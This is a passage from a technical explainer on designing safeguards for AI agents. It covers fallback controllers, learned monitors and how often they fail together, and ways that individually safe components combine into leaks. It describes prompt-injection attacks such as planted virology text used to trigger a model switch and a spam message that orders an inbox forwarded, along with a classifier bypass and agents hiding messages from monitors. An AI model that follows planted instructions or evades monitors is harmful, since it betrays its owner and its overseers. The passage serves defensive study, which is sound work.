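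Within those limits, the link helped. The team made the learned layer miss an obstacle in the next lane and ran each design ten times in a simulator. The earlier design finished the route once and the new one seven times, without a collision. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned layer alone crashed every time, but both designs stopped every time.

When a plan breaks a limit, the safety layer can also report which one to the complex controller and request another plan, instead of overriding the controller immediately. It checks the new plan and brakes if that one fails too. This adds no risk, because the safety layer still checks every plan before the car carries it out. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way without an emergency stop.

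### Safe states for a language-model agent

To use Simplex for the email assistant, a designer has to choose an equivalent of braking. There are at least four candidates, and each suits some situations better than others.

| Safe state | What it depends on | A case where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The refusal comes before any action | The owner has swallowed a cleaning product and asks what to do |
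| Pause and tell the owner | The owner can be reached | A reply to a court is due within the hour |
| Undo recent actions | Every action has a reverse | Guests have already booked travel for the meeting |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | The weaker model lacks the dangerous ability | The weaker model is easier to fool with planted text |

Anthropic uses the last of these. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the product tells the user. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic argues that an answer from a capable older model is much better for the user than a refusal. In the company's hacking tests, Fable 5 with the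 fallback on performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Developers who build their own products on the model get a refusal when a classifier fires, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains how to set up the fallback themselves.

The arrangement has the three parts of Simplex, but nobody has verified the backup or the switching rule. Opus 4.8 is also a large language model, and it is safer on these subjects mainly because it can do less. That argument has to be checked again whenever the backup changes. By August, the backup was the newer Opus 5, which could give a malicious user less help with biology than Fable 5 could, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

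The switching rule is a classifier that sometimes misses harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets it to fire on many requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin serves the same purpose as the extra 14.35 metres in the braking example. The vehicle's speed, brakes and engine determine that distance, but developers have to choose the classifier's margin by testing and judgement. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers got past the classifiers and had Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had probably allowed only requests within the safety margin. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. For biology, it later rewrote the classifier's rules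 and retrained it, which cut the number of switches by about 85%.

A stranger may also be able to trigger a switch. Opus 5 has similar checks, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says they cover everything the model reads, including files and web pages. An attacker could put a paragraph about virology in an email to move the assistant onto a weaker model, then add an instruction that the stronger model would have ignored. The switch could therefore help enforce the ban on dangerous help while weakening the ban on strangers' text causing actions, so a designer should test the backup against every requirement before relying on it for one.

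### Actions that cannot be taken back

A backup controller can make a vehicle safe by stopping it, however badly the complex controller was driving a minute earlier. But by the time an AI assistant is stopped, it may already have sent a bank statement to a stranger, and neither a refusal nor a switch to a weaker model can undo that.

The last safe moment to stop a single irreversible action is easy to find, because it comes just before the action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of irreversible actions as a practical control, though it costs money and slows the agent down. The check has to recognise these actions by what they do. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that a general-purpose text classifier classifies a command that deletes every file by the surrounding words, not by whether the command can be reversed. If an assistant has a few narrow tools, the designer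 can list the irreversible ones, but such a list does not work for a shell.

The designer can also make more actions reversible. Deleted mail can stay in a bin for 30 days, outgoing mail can wait ten minutes, and payments can go out the next morning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists related techniques: dry runs, which show the effect of an action without carrying it out; staged execution, which carries it out in steps; and compensating actions, which try to make up for it afterwards. Compensating actions often fall short. A bank may return a payment, but an apology can't make the recipient of a medical letter forget what it said. A delay helps only if a person or program checks the waiting message before it goes out.

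Finding the last safe moment is much harder when the danger comes from a sequence of actions. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to move a flight to Friday. The assistant cancels the old ticket, then finds that Friday is full. The owner had approved the change, and cancelling was a sensible first step if a seat was available. A shield could require the assistant to book the new seat before cancelling the old one, but only if someone had thought of that rule and the model of the environment allowed for full flights.

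Physics limits how far a vehicle can travel in half a second, but nothing comparable limits what a person will do with an email. If a cautious designer assumed that every recipient would publish everything, the assistant could send only public information, and most owners would soon turn that restriction off.

Stopping can cause harm. A car that brakes to a halt on a motorway may be hit from behind. Shutting OpenClaw down was safe because a half-sorted inbox does no harm, but shutting the assistant down between cancelling one ticket and buying another leaves the owner without a flight. Some tasks therefore need a few closing steps after the stop order, which conflicts with the rule that no tool call may follow it. One solution is to give those steps to a small program that runs without the model and can only complete or reverse a listed set of transactions. The rule would then prohibit only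 the model from making calls after the stop order.

That program would be a real Simplex backup. It could also hold outgoing mail, keep calendar reminders running, pay the standing orders the owner has already approved, and send a list of unfinished work. Crenshaw warns that Simplex is useless for a problem that does not divide into a minimum service and desirable extras. A small program can provide a minimum version of paying the rent but not of negotiating with the landlord, so for the negotiation the backup can only pause and tell the owner.

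## Learned monitors and whether their failures are independent

A small program can detect a payment by checking the tool call, but no fixed rule can identify dangerous advice. A question about how much of a cleaning product is harmful may come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and the facts in the answer may also be in a school textbook. Designers therefore use a learned monitor to check for dangerous advice, but it misses some cases. Adding a second monitor helps little if it misses the same cases.

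### What a learned monitor reads

To build a monitor, a developer collects examples of harmful and harmless text and trains a model to score them. The developer then picks a threshold, and the monitor blocks anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the harmful text but also more of the harmless text.

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer such as "mix two parts of the first with one part of the second" looks harmless without the request. An action classifier reads a tool call that the model proposes, as the classifier in Claude Code does before a command runs.

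False alarms matter because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but also blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 500 harmless requests, or 50 for every dangerous one.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

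A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both figures. The developers first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which took 50% more compute to run. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange but refuses none, and passes the suspicious ones (about a tenth) to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developers can set a low threshold for flagging.

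In the final system, the cheap stage is a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations instead of the text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no cost. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate monitor with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. If the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads it too. The system then combines the scores:

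final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give 0.65, and the system refuses if this is above its threshold.

Testers tried to find ways past each version. In the table, a serious gap is a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The cost column is relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

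| System | Computing cost | Serious gaps found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computing. It also refused only one query in 2,000 during a month's trial on real traffic, and some of those refusals may have been correct. The evidence that it misses fewer attacks is weaker. Testers found one gap in 198,000 attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.6 per 198,000, higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. The count also measures how often testers found a working method, not what share of dangerous requests get through.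 On a separate set of about 7,000 recorded attacks, about 1.4% succeeded against the best probe working alone.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Multiplying the miss rates of two monitors gives their joint miss rate only if the misses are independent. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller showed why the true figure is often higher, even if the teams that build the two components never meet. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result as

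P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates of components A and B. The difficulty function θ_A gives, for each case, the chance that a component developed in A's way would fail on it, and θ_B does the same for B. Their covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose two monitors check 10,000 dangerous requests, of which 1,000 are hard, perhaps because they are in a rare language. Each monitor misses a tenth of the hard requests and none of the others, so each misses 100 requests, or 1%. Even if the monitors fail independently on the hard requests, both miss a hundredth of them, or 10 requests. That is 0.1% of the total, ten times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent across all 10,000. In the formula, the product 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.0001 and the covariance is the remaining 0.0009.

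The monitors in this example share no code or data. But a miss by one is a sign that the request is hard, so the other's chance of missing it rises from 1% to 10%. The covariance can also be negative. If every request that was hard for one monitor were easy for the other, the two would never miss the same request.

These rates are averages over all incoming requests, but an attacker can choose which requests to send. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both monitors once in every 100 tries.

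The formula also applies to a monitor and the model it guards, which share the row for dangerous help in the email assistant's design matrix. So an engineer who has tested the two separately still does not know how often the requirement fails. If the model refuses every plainly worded request, the monitor matters only for disguised ones, and its miss rate on those is probably much higher than its average.

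### A second component that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which an engineer can safely multiply two small numbers. Their system has two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and fails a fraction p_A of the time. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the way that matters, however long it runs. If p_B is now the probability that B is imperfect, then

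P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, the proof assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole of B, settled before any request arrives. Once the probability that A fails on a request and the probability that B is imperfect are known, the two events are independent, so the probability of both is the product of the two. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues compare this to drawing one ball from an urn of possible requests and another from an urn of programs that the developers might have written.

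The work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so the pair resembles a Simplex design.

For the email assistant's payments, the model is channel A and the permission check is channel B. Suppose the model requests an unapproved payment on 1% of occasions, and assessors put the chance of a flaw in the check at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. If an attacker controls the model completely, p_A is 1 and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. But 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the check has a flaw at all, and an attacker who found one could use it every time.

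A learned monitor can't take the place of channel B. Evidence that it was perfect would include a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure, but nobody has a formal specification of dangerous help. A single failure in testing also disproves perfection, and testers have found misses in all of Anthropic's systems described above. With p_B at 1, the bound is p_A, so adding the monitor doesn't lower it.

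Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement slightly. Channel B may have a failure rate of up to ε, as long as ε is small enough that B will probably never fail in its lifetime. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is the chance that B does not meet this standard. A reactor might need its protection system 100 times in 50 years, so an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence that B never fails. A monitor that faced a million dangerous requests would need a rate of about 1 in 100 million. Anthropic's best probe let through more than 1 in 100 of the recorded attacks.

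A second channel also adds its own false alarms, because either channel can stop an action by itself. Even a channel that looks perfect adds them, unless engineers have also verified that it never acts when it should not.

### One cause for several failures

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for a shared reason, such as a broken sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the chance of such a failure:

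P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The total is 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Even if engineers improved both channels enough to divide p_A and p_B by ten, the total would only fall to just over 1 in 100,000.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and whichever seemed healthier was put in charge. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the pumping failure and the missing warning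 to the same mistaken way of judging whether a fuel computer was healthy.

The email assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose its designer specifies that everyone in the owner's address book may read company mail. A programmer builds the label check from that requirement, and another team uses it to train a monitor. Both components then let the assistant send confidential figures to a former employee who is still in the address book. They fail together, despite being different kinds of component, because both are based on the same wrong requirement.

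### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers used to hope that the teams would make independent mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

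Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million further cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 cases where two or more failed together.

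Some mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults in the early analysis all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, as Littlewood and Miller's formula assumes. They also warned that their result came from one small problem and did not show that N-version programming was useless.

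In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used models from several companies to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest one.

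Changing the agent or programming language did not remove the overlap. Among the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. Voting therefore protected well against unusual mistakes, but much less against mistakes that many programs shared.

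### Errors that language models share

Language models also make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

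When a model judging another model makes the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Polling more models may not solve this. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli similarly found that nine leading models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

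*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models in that study are old, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better models to make less correlated errors.

Some of these figures don't apply directly to monitors, because two monitors that can only allow or block an action always agree when both are wrong. A designer needs to know how often both are wrong about the same dangerous action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this with 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Two language models working as action monitors each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. When one model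 missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

The monitors' failures may overlap because some actions are hard for any judge, because the models share a flaw, or both. Yang tried to separate these explanations, but the share of the overlap that difficulty could explain ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The distinction matters to a designer because a second monitor with different training might correct a shared flaw but would struggle with an action that is hard for any judge.

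### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

The same problem affects the methods developers use to make models behave well. If ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failing and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing would be 1 in 10 billion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) therefore checks seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them.

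Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. In RLHF the feedback comes from people, and in RLAIF it comes from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four are more varied:

- In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the activations linked to concepts such as honesty.
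- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and training then combines their abilities in a stronger one.

In the table, an X means the condition could make the technique fail, a 0 means it should not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
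|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the extra cost of safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | X | X |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | X | X | X | X | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | X | X | X | 0 | X | 0 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 0 | X | X | X | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Narrow training causes broad misconduct | X | X | X | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | X | X | X | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
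| Good behaviour in training generalises badly | X | X | X | X | X | 0 | X |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical columns in the table, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Using all three would therefore give little more protection against the table's conditions than using one. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because bad generalisation is the only condition under which both clearly fail. Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining them, although it is not yet clear that debate works in practice.

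The table is a set of expert judgements and gives no probabilities. An X could mean a likely disaster or a remote possibility, so nobody can calculate a covariance from the table. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The similarity of the three feedback methods is easier to accept, since all three adjust one model's weights in response to judgements of its output. If training couples many requirements inside the model, adding another signal of the same kind is unlikely to separate them.

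### Making monitors fail in different ways

Buying monitors from different companies helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other differences, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, a small difference given average agreement of 42% on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Training monitors on data from separate sources might help more, but the study can't show how much because it compared finished models whose training data probably overlapped.

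Giving the monitors different inputs has a clearer benefit. Nuclear engineers do this when they have one protection channel measure temperature and another measure pressure. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the text classifiers learned from similar data, but the probe took activations as input while the classifiers took text. The scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The probe and the small text classifier together also let through fewer attacks than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

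A probe is less separate from the model it guards, however, because it depends on that model's internals. If the designer of the email assistant switches to another supplier's model, the old probe will not work, and the new supplier may not reveal the activations that a new probe would need. A monitor that reads only text can stay in place, although the designer still has to measure how often it misses what the new model lets through.

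A check that involves no learning can differ even more. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the language models missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of them, very close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

Yang also measured how many more dangerous actions the rules or a fourth language model caught after three models had already judged them. Averaged over the four possible panels of three, the rules caught about 21 more and the fourth model caught five or six. Those figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. If the reviewer catches every referred action, the rules add only about eight and the fourth model about five. The case for adding rules therefore depends partly on how reliable the reviewer is.

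A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value. Extra rules for cloud computing lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that the panels had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, but it caught about two actions per panel that all three models had missed. A designer choosing another monitor should therefore test it on the cases the existing ones miss.

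The results for fixed rules have important limits. The rules' developers had tuned them on some of the test actions and patched them after seeing others. The rules missed 52.9% of actions of an unfamiliar kind. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the rules, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none. The rules also looked for features of commands, such as deleting a database. A fixed list for dangerous advice could catch the name of a particular poison, but it would also block a pharmacist's question about it and miss a description that avoids the name.

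When several learned monitors vote, the designer can allow for their similarity. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that treating similar judges as independent can produce a confident wrong verdict. Their method estimates which judges tend to vote together and adjusts for this when combining their votes. This prevents three near-copies from counting as three independent votes, but it cannot catch a dangerous request that every judge has missed.

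A designer can learn how often monitors fail together only by testing them together. To be 95% confident that two monitors will both miss the same dangerous request less than once in 10,000 such requests, a tester needs about 30,000 representative dangerous requests with no joint miss. Much lower rates quickly become impractical to test. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at the tiny failure rates that life-critical systems require.

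A joint test also goes out of date when either monitor changes, and a supplier may change one without making it obvious. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's study, one of the judges was a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those batches, the only sign was a log field that recorded which model had answered. The email assistant should check that field on every call, and its designer should repeat the joint test whenever the version changes.

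## When safe components form an unsafe whole

The email assistant can cause harm even when no component has failed. Suppose a mail reader can open the owner's private emails but cannot send anything, and a message sender can write to anyone but cannot open the mailbox. Neither can leak an email on its own. Once the scaffold passes text from the reader to the sender, the assistant can leak every email in the mailbox, even though neither component has changed.

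An attacker also needs a way to get instructions to the model. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) therefore warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to strangers' text, and a way to send data out. Users can easily create this combination themselves, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, lets them plug tools from different suppliers into one agent. A supplier can fix a leak in its own tool but has no control over the other tools a user adds. Sometimes a single tool combines all three, such as a GitHub tool Willison describes that could read bug reports from strangers, read private code and publish changes.

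### A theorem with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of example into a theorem. The model consists of capabilities, such as reading mail, and rules about which capabilities together produce others. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. To find everything a system can do, start with its listed capabilities, A, and apply the rules in rounds:

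C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {every capability in T, for each rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ}

When a round adds nothing new, the result is the closure, written cl(A). The system is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

For the proof, three capabilities are enough. Let r be reading private mail, s be sending messages and f be leaking private mail, which is forbidden. The only rule is that r and s together produce f. Then

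cl({r}) = {r}

cl({s}) = {s}

cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

Each component passes the safety check by itself, and the combination fails it.

In a larger system, the harm can appear only after several rounds, so an engineer who looks just one step ahead would miss it. Spera's travel-booking example starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds, eight rules have produced ten more capabilities. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and travel insurance.

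The theorem depends on rules that require more than one capability at once. If every rule needed only one, some component could already do alone anything the combined system could do, and separate checks would be enough. Checking components in pairs is not enough either. If an attack requires private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, and three components each supply one of these, every pair passes and only the full set fails.

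Spera examined 900 recorded tool runs from two public benchmarks and found joint prerequisites in 383 of them, or 42.6%. The rate was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. These were ordinary dependencies, like a price comparison that needs both a flight search and a hotel search, so the figure doesn't measure how many runs were dangerous. An automated rule identified the dependencies in the benchmark with the higher rate, and Spera acknowledges that it may have counted too many or too few. A planned repeat on two more benchmarks was still unfinished.

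Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a patent pending on the method. The paper does not present the mathematics of the counterexample as new. Logicians already knew that combining two sets of facts can produce conclusions that neither set produces alone, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one.

### Checking the combined set

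Spera's theorem shows that a check cannot guarantee a safe system if it asks only whether each component could cause harm by itself. The theorem does not rule out checking the combined set, and the same paper gives a way to do this, which is to pool all the components' capabilities, compute the closure and look for anything forbidden. Spera therefore goes further than the theorem supports in concluding that an architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety, and that better component design cannot fix this.

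The number of steps in this check grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of prerequisites in any rule. With 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three prerequisites, that is about 3,200 steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that the check is equivalent to running a program in a simple form of Datalog, an established language for writing database rules. A designer can therefore use existing Datalog methods to update the answer when a user adds or removes a tool, without repeating the whole calculation.

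The check is only as reliable as its list of rules. An assistant that reads mail and loads images will pass if nobody has recorded that loading an image can send data out.

The model also treats each capability as all or nothing. An email assistant needs to read private mail, read strangers' mail and send replies, so it will always violate a rule that forbids that combination. A designer who has added a permission check can replace "sends messages" in the model with a narrower capability, "sends messages to permitted readers". But the closure calculation provides no evidence that the permission check enforces this limit, so someone has to show that separately.

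### Rules that limit combinations of powers

Some developers simply restrict the combinations. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have at most two of these three powers in a session if nobody is supervising it:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. Removing any one of the powers stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches the model. It could run in a test environment with no private data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An ordinary owner would probably accept only the limits on sending, since an assistant that ignores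 strangers or has no access to the mailbox is not much use.

The rule also lets an agent change powers during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any private files. This resembles the two-state monitor that stops a program from sending anything after it has read a file.

The rule's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, but Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent able to read untrusted text and change things may do harm without any private data. For example, a planted instruction could make the agent post abuse under its owner's name. Willison adds that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta acknowledges that the rule also does not address an agent's own mistakes, and that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it.

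### Secure components that leak together

Counting powers also misses cases in which two components together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone. Computer security researchers knew of such cases by the late 1980s. Daryl McCullough described two systems that exchange a random number of confidential messages. On request, each system publicly announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of confidential messages. Someone who hears only one announcement cannot tell whether a user has sent that system a confidential message, because the random exchange could have produced either answer.

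Now suppose the systems exchange seven messages, and one of them also receives a confidential message from a user. That system has handled eight and announces "even", while the other announces "odd". The two announcements would have matched without the user's message, so anyone who hears both knows that a user has sent something.

Each system satisfied a form of noninterference, but the system formed by connecting them did not. McCullough proposed a stricter condition, called restrictiveness, that still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. John McLean later explained that the usual theorems about combining components had not helped because they apply to properties of a single run, while noninterference compares several runs.

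Language-model agents exchange free text, which gives them many more ways to affect one another. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system because they have different information, share records and can spread planted instructions. Two agents could also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and if they did this well enough, a monitor that read every word could not detect them. The paper deliberately looks ahead to threats that are not yet common, so it gives little idea of how often they occur.

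### Assume-guarantee contracts

Restrictiveness works because it is a condition on each component that is strong enough to survive the combination. Engineers can often find such conditions by writing contracts. A contract has an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee about what the component does when the assumption holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, express this as

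M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where M is the set of runs the component can produce, G is the set of runs that satisfy the guarantee, and Ā is the set of runs that violate the assumption. Every run of the component must therefore keep the guarantee unless its surroundings have broken the assumption.

A common notation, which *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses, is ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, meaning that component C guarantees G under assumption A. The basic rule for combining two components is

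if ⟨A⟩ C₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ C₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨A⟩ C₁ with C₂ ⟨G⟩

An engineer can verify C₁ and C₂ separately, as long as C₁ guarantees what C₂ assumes. The contracts for the email assistant's ban on leaks might be as follows.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Label tracker | New data arrives with a correct list of permitted readers | Every tool call has a label that lists only people who may see the data in it |
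| Permission check | Every tool call has such a label | No call sends data to anyone missing from its label |
| Scaffold and tools | The permission check gives a decision on every call | No data leaves except through a call that the check has allowed |

Together, these contracts guarantee that the assistant never sends private text to someone who is not allowed to see it, provided the initial lists are correct. They do not cover hints about that text in the assistant's choice of actions, because none of them includes a rule about such hints.

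Suppose the tracker's designer guarantees correct labels only within one session, but the permission check assumes correct labels at all times. A confidential forecast that lost its label in the assistant's memory, like the one in *Ghost in the Agent*, could then go out by email in a later session. Testing each component against its own contract would not reveal the problem, because both would pass. An engineer could find it in advance by comparing the tracker's guarantee with the check's assumption.

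### When assumptions run in a circle

The obvious fix is to save each label with its data, but this makes the two components depend on each other. The tracker can label text from memory correctly only if the permission check saved the right label when the assistant stored the text, and the check can save the right label only if the tracker supplied it.

Circular assumptions like these can make a worthless argument look sound. Suppose the tracker's contract guarantees correct labels if the check's saved labels are correct, and the check's contract guarantees correct saved labels if the tracker's labels are correct. Both sets of labels could be wrong without breaking either contract, because "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" together do not prove either P or Q.

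The argument becomes sound if each guarantee relies only on things already established. The memory starts empty, so it contains no wrong labels. If every saved label is right up to step n, the tracker labels step n + 1 correctly, and the check then saves a correct label for that step. Neither component can make the first error, so every saved label is correct. The proof depends on the starting condition, so it no longer applies if the owner installs the tracker on an assistant whose memory already holds a year of unlabelled notes.

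*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses circular contracts for groups of learning agents. Each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations while it meets its own. This circular reasoning can work here because the obligations are all safety properties, which can be argued one step at a time. It can fail for liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. If the assistant guarantees to send an accountant's agent the receipts once the invoice arrives, and the accountant's agent guarantees to send the invoice once the receipts arrive, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

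### Components that disturb each other

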